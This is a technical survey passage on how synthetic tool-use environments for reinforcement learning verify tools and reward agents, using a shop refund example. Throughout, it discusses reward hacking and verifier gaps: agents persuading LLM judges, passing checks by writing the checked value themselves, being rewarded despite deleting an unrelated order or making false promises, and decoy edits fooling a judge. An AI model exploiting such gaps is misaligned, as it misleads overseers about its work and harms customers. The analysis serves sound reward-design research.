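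Reading the source code can reveal a fault that no call has triggered, and the "warning" verdict exists for such cases. But it may also lead the checking agent to assume that whatever the code does is correct. The agent is instructed to check whether the logic, the state change and the returned value are consistent with each other. When the refund tool with `>=` rejects 60.00, its condition, its unchanged tables and its error message all agree, although the rejection breaks the shop's rule. ScaleEnv is less exposed to this problem because its test agent decides what the correct result is before the tool runs.

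### Stricter and looser tests

*CrossEnv* (Yu, Lan and colleagues, 2026) builds tasks that span several services, such as booking a flight and a hotel, then a restaurant close to them in time and place. It uses different tests for tools that read data and tools that write it. A tool that reads data must return the right information and leave the data unchanged. Checking both would catch a `get_order` that reports the correct total but resets the order's status, which a test of the output alone would miss.

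When a tool creates, updates or deletes something, Yu and colleagues' tests check the change and then confirm it with further queries. In the shop, a test would call `refund_order` and then ask `get_order` for the status. Checking the tables directly would show whether the refund was recorded, but not whether an agent could see it. If `get_order` returned an old copy of the order, the agent would believe that its refund had failed even though the database was correct. They also test invalid inputs and conflicting operations, which in the shop could include a second refund of order 17. A tool that fails goes back to the coding agent for repair. They consider the environment complete only when every tool that the task requires has passed.

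*ENVFACTORY* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) bases its tools on documentation of real services that a search agent finds online. It checks that each tool matches its description, runs, returns the expected result and changes the database correctly. Each tool is called two or three times in each prepared scenario, including once at the edge of the permitted range where that makes sense and once with bad input where error handling needs testing. The testing model then saves the state and compares it with the starting state plus the expected changes.

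Each scenario is labeled to show whether the tools should accept or reject its data, so rejecting invalid data counts as a pass. When tests fail, a revising agent must first decide whether the code or the scenario is at fault. ScaleEnv's debugging agent faces the same choice, but Xu and colleagues give explicit criteria for it. For example, a scenario is at fault if it refers to an order that isn't in its data. Testing and revision continue until everything passes or the agents reach the revision limit. The method produced 85 environments with 842 tools, and 93% of attempts to build an environment succeeded.

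Xu and colleagues also forbid tools from reading the computer's clock. The current time is stored as a field in the state, and random choices must use a fixed seed. Without such rules, two correct runs can end in different states. For example, one of the job-seeking tools published by Tu and colleagues archives old applications and stamps each one with the real time. Any comparison with an expected state has to ignore the timestamp column, so a fault there would go unnoticed.

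*Agent-World* (2026), from Renmin University of China and ByteDance, works on a much larger scale, with 1,978 environments and 19,822 tools. One coding agent writes both the tool and its tests, and the tool stays if it compiles and passes more than half of them. When tests are unreliable, this low pass mark keeps a single bad test from rejecting a good tool, but it also lets through tools with real faults. The refund tool with `>=` would stay because it passes two of the three tests in the table above. Using the same agent for both tasks adds to the risk, since an agent that misunderstands the refund rule will probably make the same mistake in the tool and the tests.

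ASTRA, another pipeline that generates tools as code, uses an even weaker test, which passes a tool if its output contains the target answer. Suppose the question is "what was the total of order 17?" and the target is 60.00. A tool that looks up the order passes, but so does one that always returns 60.00, and one that prints the entire orders table. If the target were a refund amount, a refund tool that returned "refunded 60.00" without saving anything would also pass. The test includes no bad inputs and no check of the state. It is adequate if the agent will only make the one call that the question needs. In reinforcement learning, though, the agent explores, and if it looks up order 18, whose total is 25.00, the tool that always returns 60.00 will give it the wrong answer.

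The table shows what would happen to the refund tool with `>=` in each pipeline, assuming that the tests include a full refund.

| Pipeline | What has to pass | After a failure | The faulty refund tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu and colleagues | every test of the tool | repair of the tool or the test data | goes back for repair |
| *EnvScaler* | 85% of calls to the whole environment | the environment is out if it scores too low | stays, unless other tools are bad too |
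| Yu and colleagues | every tool that the task requires | repair and another test | goes back for repair |
| Xu and colleagues | every test, within a limit on revisions | repair of the tool or the scenario | goes back for repair |
| *Agent-World* | more than half of the tool's tests | the tool is out | stays |

### Testing tools in combination

Two tools can pass all their own tests and still not work together. Suppose `find_orders` returns order numbers as text, "17", while `refund_order` expects the number 17. Each tool's test database contains data in the form that tool expects, so both tools pass. The fault appears only when an agent gives `refund_order` an order number from `find_orders`.

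Trying every possible sequence of tools would take far too long. With 50 tools, there are 6.25 million sequences of four calls, even before counting different arguments. Developers therefore draw a tool dependency graph, in which each tool is a point and an arrow from one tool to another means the second may need output from the first. In the shop, an arrow runs from `find_orders` to `get_order`, which needs an order number, and another runs from `get_order` to `refund_order`, which needs the total.

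In ScaleEnv, an agent examines the tools in pairs and looks for three kinds of link. One tool may produce a value that the other takes as input, one may have to run before the other is allowed, or both may use the same table. Xu and colleagues begin with a method that takes less compute. It scores how similar each output's description is to each input's description and adds a link where the score is high enough. A language model then removes false links and adds missing ones. The model has to add any links for tools such as `delete_all_notes`, which has no input or output to compare.

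Yu and colleagues use a different graph, in which the points are kinds of things, such as people, cities and hotels, and the arrows are the tools that connect them. A flight service and a restaurant service both deal with people and cities, so their graphs join at those points. The services' data must also agree. If the booking service and the map service hold different addresses for the same hotel, even correct calls won't give a sensible result, so the pipeline reconciles the records before it runs anything.

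The next step is to pick a chain of tools from the graph. *Agent-World* takes a random walk along the arrows, favouring those with higher weights. An arrow has a weight of 3 if the second tool strictly needs the output of the first, 2 if it could get the value elsewhere and 1 if the tools are unrelated. A plain random walk can reach a tool before anything has supplied all its inputs. Xu and colleagues prevent this by requiring that every necessary input comes either from the user or from an earlier tool. For example, a customer knows which city to search in but not the internal number of a hotel. When such a number is missing, the procedure works backwards through the graph, up to three levels deep, to add a tool that provides it.

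Developers then run the chain. In ScaleEnv, a language model writes the chain as a short program that passes the result of each call to the next, and a model creates a starting database to suit it. For the shop, the program would find the customer's orders, read the total of order 17 and refund that amount. If `find_orders` returned text and `refund_order` required a number, the program would stop with an error. If the program runs to the end, the task has at least one solution with these tools and this data, and its final state can later serve as the ground truth for the reward.

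A training environment has to support more than the correct path, because the agent will try others. It might look up the customer's address or check an earlier delivery, and if the database lacks those rows, the attempt may end in an error that has nothing to do with the agent's skill. Tu and colleagues therefore extend each chain through the graph. They add a neighbouring tool only if the tools already included can supply what it needs, run it with real arguments, and fix the data if the call fails. Each task has at least 20 tools that work on its database. They also add irrelevant records, such as other orders by the same customer, so the agent has to pick out the right one.

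A chain that runs to the end shows that its tools fit together, but the result can still be wrong. For example, the program would finish without an error even if `refund_order` never changed the status. Yu and colleagues also reset all the databases and replay the chain, which must give the same outcome and pass every check again. This can expose tools that depend on the clock or on data left over from an earlier run. Then they let an agent attempt the task five times from the written instruction, and keep the task only if at least two attempts succeed. *Agent-World* applies a similar rule.

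The five attempts are a useful safeguard, because a tool that blocks every full refund would make all of them fail and the filter would remove the task. But the rule does not separate impossible tasks from difficult ones. An agent that can solve a sound task one time in five will succeed at least twice in five attempts only 26% of the time. The filter would therefore remove about three quarters of such tasks, even though GRPO reinforces each success most strongly on them.

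## The case for rewarding the final state of the database

Once the tools work, code can determine the reward by comparing the tables the agent left with the tables the task required.

The method goes back to a benchmark for customer-service agents. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, gave an agent a retail or airline database, tools to read and change it, and a written policy, and had GPT-4 play the customer. Two good agents can hold quite different conversations about the same request, which makes conversations hard to grade, but both should leave the same database. For each task, the researchers wrote down the calls that should change the database. Code then compared the agent's final database with the one that those calls produce. The reward has two factors:

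$$r = r_{\text{action}} \times r_{\text{output}}$$

Here $r_{\text{action}}$ is 1 if the two databases are identical, and $r_{\text{output}}$ is 1 if the agent's messages contain all the information the customer needed. Otherwise each is 0. In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If she can only do the return or the exchange, she prefers whichever saves her more money, and she wants to know how much each would save. The agent gets a reward of 1 if its only change to the database is the return of the bottle and its messages contain the strings "54.04" and "41.64". The number of times it looks things up doesn't affect the reward.

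This comparison is fair only if the task has a single right outcome. If the simulated customer's instructions don't mention a payment method, for example, the customer may choose a different card each time, and an agent that acts correctly will sometimes fail the comparison. Yao and colleagues looked for such gaps by running each retail task more than 40 times and examining the ones with low success rates.

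Even with clear instructions, the simulated customer can make a mistake that makes the agent lose its reward. In *τ²-Bench*, Barres, Dong and colleagues (2025) reported a customer error rate of 40% in the retail domain, including 12% critical errors. In their new telecom domain, where the state of a simulated phone limits what the customer can do and report, the rates were 16% and 6%. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which also uses τ-bench, concludes that simulated users are unreliable substitutes for people.

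The telecom tasks also use a different check. Each task combines small faults, such as a phone in airplane mode, with the calls that fix them. It includes assertions, which are conditions the final state must meet, such as the phone's service status being "connected". Any sequence of calls that makes the assertions true passes, even if the rest of the database differs from the reference solution's.

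Later designs use both kinds of check. *When Interfaces Speak* (2026) tests agents that build forms for the customer to fill in, and requires an exact match of the final database. Yu and colleagues generate training tasks with several rules about the tool outputs and the final state, and the agent must satisfy all of them. *ToolSpace* (Dong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) checks the final state, important states along the way and certain fields in the results. It gives a reward of 1 if everything passes and 0 otherwise.

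### Why persuasive text earns nothing

Tu and colleagues say they didn't use an LLM judge because it needs a lot of computing power and is vulnerable to reward hacking. They trained their smaller model for 48 steps with 1,024 attempts per step, so a judge would have had to read roughly 49,000 attempts. Comparing tables takes almost no computing power. It also always produces the same result for the same state, so differences in reward within a GRPO group can't come from inconsistent judging.

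The argument about reward hacking follows from how they define the reward:

$$r = \mathcal{R}(s_T^{\text{env}}, u)$$

where $s_T^{\text{env}}$ is the database at the end of the attempt and $u$ is what the user wanted. The conversation is not an input to this function, and a message to the user leaves the database unchanged. Two attempts that make the same tool calls therefore earn the same reward, whatever the agent writes. With an LLM judge, training could raise the reward by making the agent more persuasive. With a state check, it has to change which calls the agent makes or what information it gets from the customer.

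This protection depends on the quality of the tools. An agent cannot record a refund of 600.00 on a 60.00 order if `refund_order` rejects it, which is one reason to test the tools first. But some tools store whatever the agent gives them. One published *EnvScaler* task takes place in a messaging app where every new message starts with the status "sent". The agent must send an invitation, change its status to "delivered" with another tool, and write to a colleague that delivery is confirmed. A check then looks for the word "delivered" in the table, but the agent entered that value itself. The argument is therefore strongest for fields that a tool computes, such as an order's status after a refund, and weak for fields that the agent fills in freely.

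### ScaleEnv's ground-truth state

Writing expected outcomes by hand, as people did for τ-bench, is too slow for thousands of training tasks. ScaleEnv, a pipeline by Tu and colleagues, instead runs each task's chain of tool calls and stores the final database as the ground-truth state. A language model writes the user's request from the same chain, so that the request, the solution and the expected result agree.

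An exact comparison would reject nearly every correct attempt. Suppose the shop's refunds table also has a refund ID, which the tool generates at random, and a note, which the agent writes. Two correct refunds would almost never match in either column. ScaleEnv therefore applies one of three rules to each column.

| Rule | Columns | Comparison | In the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exempt | generated IDs and optional columns that don't affect success | none | refund ID |
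| Hard constraint | critical values, such as prices, quantities and timestamps | exactly the same text or number | order number, amount, status |
| Semantic alignment | descriptive text | similar meaning | note |

If the known solution contains the note "customer asked for a refund" and the agent writes "refund requested by customer", loose matching accepts the agent's note. The risk is that similar texts can differ in the one word that matters. "Left sleeve torn" and "right sleeve torn" would probably match, although a tailor would need to know which sleeve to repair.

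One of the published job-seeking tools takes the time of an update as an argument, so comparing timestamps exactly is reasonable if the user has stated the time. An exact comparison can't work for a tool that reads the computer's clock.

### EnvScaler's check functions

*EnvScaler* has no known solution to run. A language model reads the starting database, the tools and the rules, and writes a task that must change the database. Another prompt splits the task into a checklist of conditions, each beginning with "Has", such as "Has the status of order 17 been set to 'refunded'?". For each of the $K$ conditions, a model then writes a Python function that takes the final state and returns true or false. If $f_k$ is 1 when the function for condition $k$ returns true and 0 when it returns false, the reward is the share that pass:

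$$r = \frac{f_1 + f_2 + \dots + f_K}{K}$$

The instructions for writing the functions resemble ScaleEnv's column rules. If the task gives an exact value, the function must require that value. If a field is random or depends on the time, the function only checks that the field exists and has the right type. For open requests such as "add a remark", it accepts any text that isn't empty. Writing the checks for one task takes about 35,000 tokens and costs 2.4 cents, and running them is practically free.

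*EnvScaler* gives two reasons for testing a task with many small functions. A model can write a function for one condition more easily than a single test for the whole task, and the agent can earn credit for part of the work. The paper also argues that a task often has several valid solutions, so developers shouldn't treat one sequence of tool calls as the only correct one. This is a good objection to comparing an agent's calls with a reference list, but it applies less to ScaleEnv, which compares only the final states.

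### Four attempts at one refund

The refund task shows where the two designs agree and differ. The shop has the tools `find_orders`, `get_order` and `refund_order`, and now also `delete_order`. At the start, orders 17 and 18 have the status "paid" and the refunds table is empty. The user asks for a full refund of order 17, whose total is 60.00.

For ScaleEnv, the known solution reads the total and refunds it. The ground-truth state has one refund of 60.00 for order 17, order 17 has the status "refunded", and order 18 is unchanged. For *EnvScaler*, suppose the model writes four conditions:

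1. Has a refund been recorded for order 17?
2. Has a refund of 60.00 been recorded for order 17?
3. Has the status of order 17 been set to "refunded"?
4. Has the total of order 17 been set to 60.00?

The fourth is a poor condition, since the total was 60.00 all along, but models do write such conditions.

| Attempt | Final state | ScaleEnv's reward | *EnvScaler*'s reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Reads order 17 and refunds 60.00 | as in the ground truth | 1 | 4/4 = 1 |
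| B. Lists all the customer's orders, reads both and refunds 60.00 on order 17 | as in the ground truth | 1 | 4/4 = 1 |
| C. Refunds 50.00 | one refund of 50.00, order 17 still "paid" | 0 | 2/4 = 0.5 |
| D. Refunds 60.00, then deletes order 18 | correct refund, order 18 missing | 0 | 4/4 = 1 |

Both designs treat A and B alike, because looking up more orders doesn't change the database. Yu and colleagues tested the same property on a sample of their own tasks. Runs that made the queries in a different order still earned full credit if the results stayed the same, but runs that skipped a required operation did not.

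The designs treat C and D differently, which changes what the model learns. ScaleEnv's rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so GRPO gives A and B an advantage of +1 and C and D an advantage of −1. With EnvScaler's rewards, the advantage is about −1.73 for C and +0.58 for the other three. Attempt D deleted a customer's order, and training with EnvScaler's rewards would make that deletion more likely.

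ScaleEnv can reject an acceptable attempt when a task has more than one acceptable final state. If the agent refunds 30.00 twice, the customer has all the money back, but the table now has two rows and order 17 is still "paid", because the tool changes the status only when a single refund equals the total. ScaleEnv gives this attempt 0. Under *EnvScaler*, the result for the second condition depends on how the model wrote the function. A function that adds up the refunds would accept the attempt, but one that looks for a row with 60.00 would not. A shop might well want a single refund, but then the user's request or the shop's policy should specify that.

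### Partial credit and conditions that were already true

Partial credit matters most on hard tasks. *EnvScaler* reports that Qwen3-8B received an average reward of 0.58 on 50 sampled tasks, and that the best of eight attempts averaged 0.69. At most 69% of the tasks can therefore have had a perfect attempt. On at least 30% of the tasks, an all-or-nothing reward would have been zero for all eight attempts, and those tasks would have given GRPO no training signal.

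The same effect appears in the shop example. Suppose two of four attempts refund the wrong amount, 50.00, and two do nothing. ScaleEnv gives all four a reward of 0. *EnvScaler*'s conditions give 0.5 to the wrong refunds and 0.25 to doing nothing, so the wrong refunds get an advantage of +1. A wrong refund may be a useful step towards the right amount. But in a real shop, it may be harder to correct than a missing one, and a plain count of conditions ignores that difference.

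Doing nothing earns 0.25 because the fourth condition is true from the start. *EnvScaler*'s published messaging task has the same flaw. The agent should add Gabby Fields to one user's contacts, and the second of nine functions checks whether any user has a contact with her name and phone number. Another user already does, so the function returns true from the start and an agent that does nothing earns 1/9.

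Under GRPO, this free credit does no harm if every attempt receives it. Suppose $m$ of the $K$ conditions are true at the start and stay true in every attempt, and attempt $i$ satisfies $x_i$ of the others. Its reward is $(m + x_i)/K$. GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes $m/K$, and divides by the standard deviation, which removes the factor $1/K$, so the advantage depends only on the $x_i$.

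The free credit matters when a trainer compares rewards across tasks. *EnvScaler* trains with Reinforce++, which normalises advantages over the whole batch of tasks. An agent that does nothing on a task where several conditions are already met can therefore get a higher advantage than one that makes progress on a hard task, unless the trainer first subtracts each task's average reward.

An attempt can also lose reward by making a true condition false. Suppose the conditions are that order 17 has a refund of 60.00, that its status is "refunded", and that it has no refund of any other amount. Doing nothing earns 1/3, and refunding 50.00 earns 0. If no attempt in the group succeeds, GRPO makes doing nothing more likely, and the model may stop issuing refunds before it finds the right amount.

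Developers can find these conditions by running every check on the starting database. Barres and colleagues apply a similar test to whole tasks, confirming that a task counts as unsolved until every step of the solution has run. Yu and colleagues make sure that records the agent should create aren't already in the starting data. A condition that should stay true, such as "order 18 still exists", is still useful, but it should be a requirement rather than add credit. The code could multiply the rest of the reward by 0 when the condition fails, as SynthAgent's formula does for forbidden behaviour.

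### Catching unwanted changes

ScaleEnv rejects attempt D even though nobody thought to write a test for order 18. The ground-truth state contains the whole database, so any difference in a column that isn't exempt counts against the agent. The disadvantage is that harmless differences count too. If `get_order` updated a "last viewed" column, for example, attempt B would fail for looking at order 18 unless the developers had exempted that column.

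*EnvScaler*'s functions check only what is on the checklist, which comes from the task. A user who asks for a refund of order 17 has no reason to add that order 18 should not be deleted. In the messaging task, none of the nine functions would fail if the agent also deleted an unrelated message between two other users.

AppWorld, the suite of personal-app tasks, has tests for both problems. According to *When Interfaces Speak*, its 750 tasks use state-based unit tests that cover task completion and unintended changes. It has also become an important place to train agents as well as test them, as *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) notes. A test of this kind for the shop could look like this:

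```python
def check(initial, final):
    expected = copy.deepcopy(initial.orders)
    expected[17].status = "refunded"
    return (final.orders == expected
            and len(final.refunds) == 1
            and final.refunds[0].order_id == 17
            and final.refunds[0].amount == 60.00)
```

The function copies the original orders table, makes the one change that the task allows, and requires the final table to match the edited copy. It accepts attempts A and B and rejects C, D, and any attempt in which the agent does nothing. The refund ID and the note can contain anything, because the function never reads them. Unlike *EnvScaler*'s functions, it receives the initial state as well as the final one, so it can detect changes to records that the task never mentions.

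Such a test needs a list of permitted changes. The list is short for a refund but would be much longer for a task such as "tidy up my calendar", where moving, merging and deleting events could all be right. Assertions like those in the telecom domain are easier to write for open tasks but catch fewer unwanted changes. If an agent fixes the phone and also switches on roaming for no reason, the service status is still "connected", and the attempt passes unless another assertion covers roaming.

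### What the final database does not contain

If a customer only asks for the total of order 17, an agent that does nothing passes the comparison. The same happens when the right response is to refuse a request that breaks the shop's policy. *EnvScaler* avoids the problem by requiring every task to change the database, but its agents get no reward for answering a question well or for correctly leaving the database unchanged.

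Questions like this also come up inside larger tasks. One of ScaleEnv's published conversations opens with a user asking for an overview of all their applications for energy analyst jobs. The agent searches for the applications and reads the histories of eight. None of this changes the database, so comparing final states can't show whether the overview was correct.

τ-bench deals with questions by searching the agent's messages for the expected strings. This is cheap, but it is easy to get wrong in both directions. If the expected string is "60.00", the code rejects "you will get 60 dollars back" and accepts "you will get 160.00 back", which contains the same characters. It also accepts "I could not refund the 60.00".

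A state check also misses errors in the agent's closing message. An agent can make the correct refund and then promise that the money will arrive within the hour, when the shop's policy is five days. The final state is right and the reward is 1, so GRPO reinforces the false promise along with the refund.

Rules about how the agent should work are the hardest to check, because breaking them may not change the final database. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that an agent can earn the full reward in τ-bench even if it breaks the shop's policy by returning an item without asking the customer to confirm. In the messaging task, the agent should validate Gabby's phone number before sending anything, but the validation tool only reads data, so skipping it doesn't affect the final database. The final database would also be the same if an agent looked at another customer's orders, or deleted a record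 and recreated it with the same contents.

Developers can catch some of these steps by checking more than the final state. Dong and colleagues also check intermediate states, which could reveal a record that was missing for part of the attempt. ToolSandbox, another benchmark for tool use, defines forbidden events as well as milestones that the agent should reach. Barres and colleagues can require every call in the known solution to appear in the trajectory. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) separately reports the database match and the share of expected actions that the agent carried out. In the shop, code could search the trajectory for a call to `get_order(17)` before the refund.

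Requiring particular calls loses part of the advantage of state checks, because an agent that learned the total from `find_orders` would fail this test although it did nothing wrong. It is also hard to check with code whether a customer who said "go on then" was giving permission for a refund. For conditions like that, Barres and colleagues allow assertions in ordinary language, such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue", which have to be judged by a reader who understands the conversation.

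## The case for a judge that reads the results of code checks

In a code-augmented judge, code supplies evidence from the database and a language model decides the reward. Wang and colleagues make the fullest argument for this design. Their pipeline, Agent World Model, produced 1,000 environments with 35,062 tools and 10,000 tasks. They designed its rewards assuming that some of the generated code would be wrong.

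### How Agent World Model builds an environment

The pipeline starts from the names of 100 popular websites. A language model extends them to 1,000 scenarios, and a filter favours applications that create, change and delete records over sites that people only read. The model then writes ten tasks for each scenario, before any database or tool exists. The tasks serve as requirements for everything that follows, as they would in a software project. "Refund order 17 in full", for example, implies a table of orders with totals and a place to record refunds. The model then writes, in this order:

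1. the database schema
2. sample data, including the records that the tasks need, such as a paid order 17
3. a specification of the tools
4. the Python code of the tools, about 2,000 lines per environment
5. verification code for each task.

Unlike ScaleEnv, Agent World Model has no known solution to run, and therefore no ground-truth state to compare an attempt with.

The pipeline runs each component as soon as the model has written it. If the component fails, a separate model call condenses the error into a short summary of the likely cause, and the generating model tries again with that summary in its prompt. The model gets up to five tries per component and used 1.13 on average. The pipeline tolerates a failure rate of up to about 10% in the schema and the sample data.

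This loop is much weaker than the unit tests in ScaleEnv. The finished tools pass if their server starts, responds to a health check and lists the tools. The faulty `refund_order` that rejects a full refund would pass, because no check calls it with 60.00. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the loop corrects runtime errors without checking whether the code makes sense. Their verifier therefore has to handle faults during training that other pipelines try to remove beforehand.

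### Evidence from code, verdict from a model

The verification code for a task is a Python function that queries two copies of the database, one from before the attempt and one from after it, and returns a set of findings. Unlike *EnvScaler*'s functions, it doesn't decide whether a condition passes. The model that writes it also describes, in plain language, which findings would indicate success and which would indicate failure. Writing one function costs about two cents.

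In one published task, the agent must find the song "Blinding Lights" and save it to an existing playlist called "Driving Vibes". The task's checking function reports whether the playlist and the song exist, how many songs the playlist had before and after, which songs are new, and whether "Blinding Lights" is one of them. If the agent also added a second song, "Blinding Lights" would still be reported as new, but the list of new songs would show the extra one. A judge can take that into account even if no one wrote a rule for it. However, the function queries only this playlist, so its results would not show the judge that the agent had emptied another.

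The judge, which was GPT-5 in the training runs, receives the task, the trajectory, the verification code and its findings, and the two descriptions. It returns one of four verdicts.

| Verdict | Meaning | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Completed | the trajectory shows success and the database confirms it | 1.0 |
| Partially Completed | the agent made progress but did not finish | 0.1 |
| Agent Error | the agent made mistakes, such as passing invalid arguments | 0 |
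| Environment Error | a fault in the environment blocked the agent | 0 |

A badly formatted tool call never reaches the judge. It ends the attempt at once with a reward of −1.

Under GRPO, the effect of the 0.1 reward for partial work depends on the other attempts in the group. Suppose one of eight attempts completes the task, two make partial progress and five earn 0. The partial attempts then get an advantage of about −0.15, so training makes them slightly less likely. If no attempt completes the task and only one earns 0.1, its advantage is +2.65. A reward of 1.0 would have given it the same advantage, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. On the hardest tasks, a mistaken "Partially Completed" can therefore do as much harm as a mistaken "Completed".

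The verdict "Environment Error" helps developers find broken tools, but it doesn't prevent the agent from being penalized for them. If other attempts in the group avoid the fault and succeed, the blocked attempt gets a negative advantage, just as it would if the agent had made a mistake.

### Why Wang and colleagues don't leave the decision to code

Developers who base a reward only on code assume that they can specify success completely and observe it reliably in the database. Wang and colleagues call this assumption fragile because even real services suffer temporary failures and half-finished operations, and generated services also have bugs. They point out that maintainers had to revise established benchmarks, including τ²-bench, after checks failed correct attempts or passed incorrect ones.

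In one reported case, an agent has to create a routine. A tool malfunctions during the attempt, and the database is the same before and after. A check that expects a change would report a failure. But the judge marks the task as completed because the trajectory shows that the request was idempotent, meaning that repeating it has no further effect.

This is a good argument against checks that require a change, but a weaker one against state checks in general. If the routine was already in the database, a check that only looked for it in the final state would have accepted the attempt too. The function for "Driving Vibes" has the same weakness, because it reports "Blinding Lights" as added only if the song was missing at the start. A judge that overrules the code in a case like this also risks passing an agent that did nothing and claimed success, since that would leave the database unchanged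 as well.

In another case, a tool error misleads the agent into creating a duplicate of an event and adding a session to the duplicate. Every later call succeeds, so a judge that sees only the trajectory could easily accept the attempt. The verification code shows that the original event has not changed, so the judge rejects the attempt.

The results of code checks can also help the judge grade tasks that ask the agent a question. When an agent has to summarise the bids on an item, for example, the verification code can calculate the correct figures from the database, and the judge can compare them with the agent's answer, however the agent words it.

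The judge is not very expensive. Wang and colleagues paid about $1.80 per training step for GPT-5 to judge up to 1,024 attempts. Judging all 96 steps of a run would therefore cost about $173, which weakens Tu and colleagues' objection that judges need too much computing power. Wang and colleagues also found that models trained with the combined verifier generally did better than those trained with either a judge or code alone.

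### How consistent the verdicts are

Unlike a state check, a judge can give different verdicts on the same attempt. Wang and colleagues tested how often this happens on 100 trajectories from an agent in training. Three models each judged every trajectory five times, with access to the code's findings. The table shows how often each model's five verdicts disagreed on whether the agent had completed the task.

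| Judge | Trajectories with at least one dissenting reading | Agreement between pairs of readings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 9.2% | 95.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.0% | 91.8% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 23.7% | 88.1% |

Training normally uses a single reading, so it matters more how often one reading differs from the majority. The two columns imply that this happened in about 2.7% of readings for GPT-5.1 and 7% for Qwen3.5. In a training step with 1,024 attempts, about 27 rewards would be unreliable with GPT-5.1 and about 73 with Qwen3.5. Most would do little damage, but if 15 of 16 attempts at a task correctly receive 0 and the last receives 1 by mistake, that last attempt's advantage is +3.87.

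Wang and colleagues conclude that the judge is reliable enough for training, but the test shows only that its verdicts are consistent. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, as with SynthAgent's judge. Measuring accuracy would require comparing the verdicts with labels from people who had inspected both the trajectory and the database.

### Counting the judge's score only after the check passes

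In Agent World Model, the judge may overrule the code. The judge's prompt includes the warning that the code's findings may be wrong and the instruction "Do not fully rely on them." Other developers prevent overruling with a gate, a rule that sets the reward to 0 whenever a code check fails. *CHI-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on healthcare paperwork, uses the strictest version, in which an attempt passes only if it satisfies the code checks and wins a majority vote of an LLM judge.

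Wang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What to Change*, used a gate in training. Their agents tutor students and keep records of what each student has learned. In one example, a student asks for an explanation of conditional probability and a handout. The agent writes a good handout but also logs a learning event, which automatically updates the student's profile even though the student has not solved any problems. Before training, 169 of 180 attempts by Qwen3.8-27B passed a judge of the content, but 77 of those failed the checks on the records or the order of work.

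Their reward for an attempt $\tau$ is

$$R(\tau) = (1 - C)\,(0.35\,T + 0.35\,P + 0.30\,J)$$

where $T$ is the share of required changes and other tool effects that the agent achieved, $P$ is the share of rules about the order of work that it followed, and $J$ is the judge's score. $C$ is 1 if the agent made a forbidden change, such as editing a protected file, and 0 otherwise. Code saves the state before and after every tool call, so it notices a forbidden change even if the agent later reverses it.

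The judge used by Wang, Su and colleagues doesn't see the results of the code checks. It reads the conversation, the saved files and records, and the tool replies, and it must cite a numbered piece of evidence for its scores. If it cites evidence that doesn't exist, it has to try again. Wang, Su and colleagues also exclude from training any attempt disrupted by a runtime error, which is fairer to the agent than giving it a reward of 0, as Agent World Model does.

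Training left the share of attempts that passed the content judge at about 94% but raised the weighted share that passed everything from 51% to 81%. The improvement therefore came almost entirely from reducing errors that code could detect. The researchers trained only with the complete formula, so the gate's own contribution is unknown.

A small experiment in *Local-First RSI* (2026) isolates the effect of using a code test instead of an LLM judge. The system proposes changes to its own instructions and keeps those that pass a test. The experiment inserted a decoy 11 times, each a change worded to sound good but not an improvement. The code test kept none of them, while a judge with 32 billion parameters kept eight. Eleven decoys and one fairly small judge can't establish a general rate, but the reason for the difference is general. The code compared outputs with expected results without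 reading the decoys' persuasive wording.

### Five rules from a failed training run

Adding a judge's score to the results of code checks can go wrong even when the judge and the checks both work as designed. *Joint Optimization of Tool Creation and Use for Large Language Model Agents* (Tam, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that collapsed after five steps. The run trained a small model to write tools, each made up of a Python function and a schema listing the function's name and parameters for other models to use. The reward added together a code check that the function matched the schema, the share of test questions that another model answered correctly with the tool, and half of an LLM judge's score.

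Over the first five steps of the run, the share of tools that failed the code check fell from 35% to under 3%. It then jumped to 24% at step 6 and rose to 29% at step 7. Most of the failures at step 6 were schemas that named a function missing from the code. For example, a schema might name `find_lcm` when the code contained several helper functions but none with that name.

The code check gave a broken tool 0, but the judge's scoring rule only halved its score. If the judge gave the tool 0.4 after the reduction, its reward would be 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. In a group whose average reward was below 0.2, GRPO would make broken tools more likely, which Tam and colleagues call a gradient leak.

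The leak is a real danger, but it may not have caused this collapse. Tam and colleagues also report that their system ended attempts that were missing a function before the judge scored them. If so, those attempts could not have earned the 0.2. Their other explanation fits better, which is that the judge favoured code divided into several functions, a style that had also done well on the test questions. The model adopted this style so thoroughly that it stopped giving any function the name in the schema.

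The researchers derived five rules from the failure.

| Rule | The problem behind it | Applied to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| If code treats a fault as fatal, the judge must give it 0 too | the judge only halved its score for a missing function | no half marks for a polite message when there is no refund |
| The judge's prompt must state every requirement that code enforces, with a scored bad example | the prompt praised clear names but never required the named function to exist | the prompt includes a false "refund issued" with a score of 0 |
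| Developers should track each kind of failure separately | the average rewards gave no warning at step 5 | a chart of attempts that claim a refund without recording one |
| The judge's score counts only if the code check passes | a broken tool could earn 0.2 | no reward from the judge until the refund is in the table |
| Code should enforce any requirement that it can check exactly | the model learned a style that the judge favoured and broke the naming rule | code checks the amount, and the judge assesses the explanation |

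These rules are sensible, but one failed run can't show how much each one helps. Just before the collapse, the run also loaded a new version of the model that answers the test questions. The tools that reached this version did almost as well as before, which suggests the new version was not the main cause of the collapse.

Tam and colleagues kept the judge despite the failure. In their final system, its score is a separate reward, and the trained model reached 78% on kinds of problems it had not practised, compared with 68% for a version trained without the judge.

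### Rules that can only subtract

A gate needs a check that can recognise success or a fatal error, but for many steps in a long task, code can recognise only a few kinds of bad behaviour. *Lean4AgenticRL* (Wang, Friedland and colleagues, 2026) uses these limited checks only to deduct reward, for agents that repair software and work at a computer's command line.

Each step of an attempt can receive three signals. The outcome $\alpha$ is +1 if the finished work passes its tests and −1 if it doesn't. The stage reward $\beta$ is +1 if the agent reached the goal of the current stage, such as finding the cause of a bug, and −1 if it didn't. Code checks whether some of these goals were met, and an LLM judge checks the rest. The third signal, $\gamma$, is −1 if the step breaks any of a list of coded rules and 0 otherwise.

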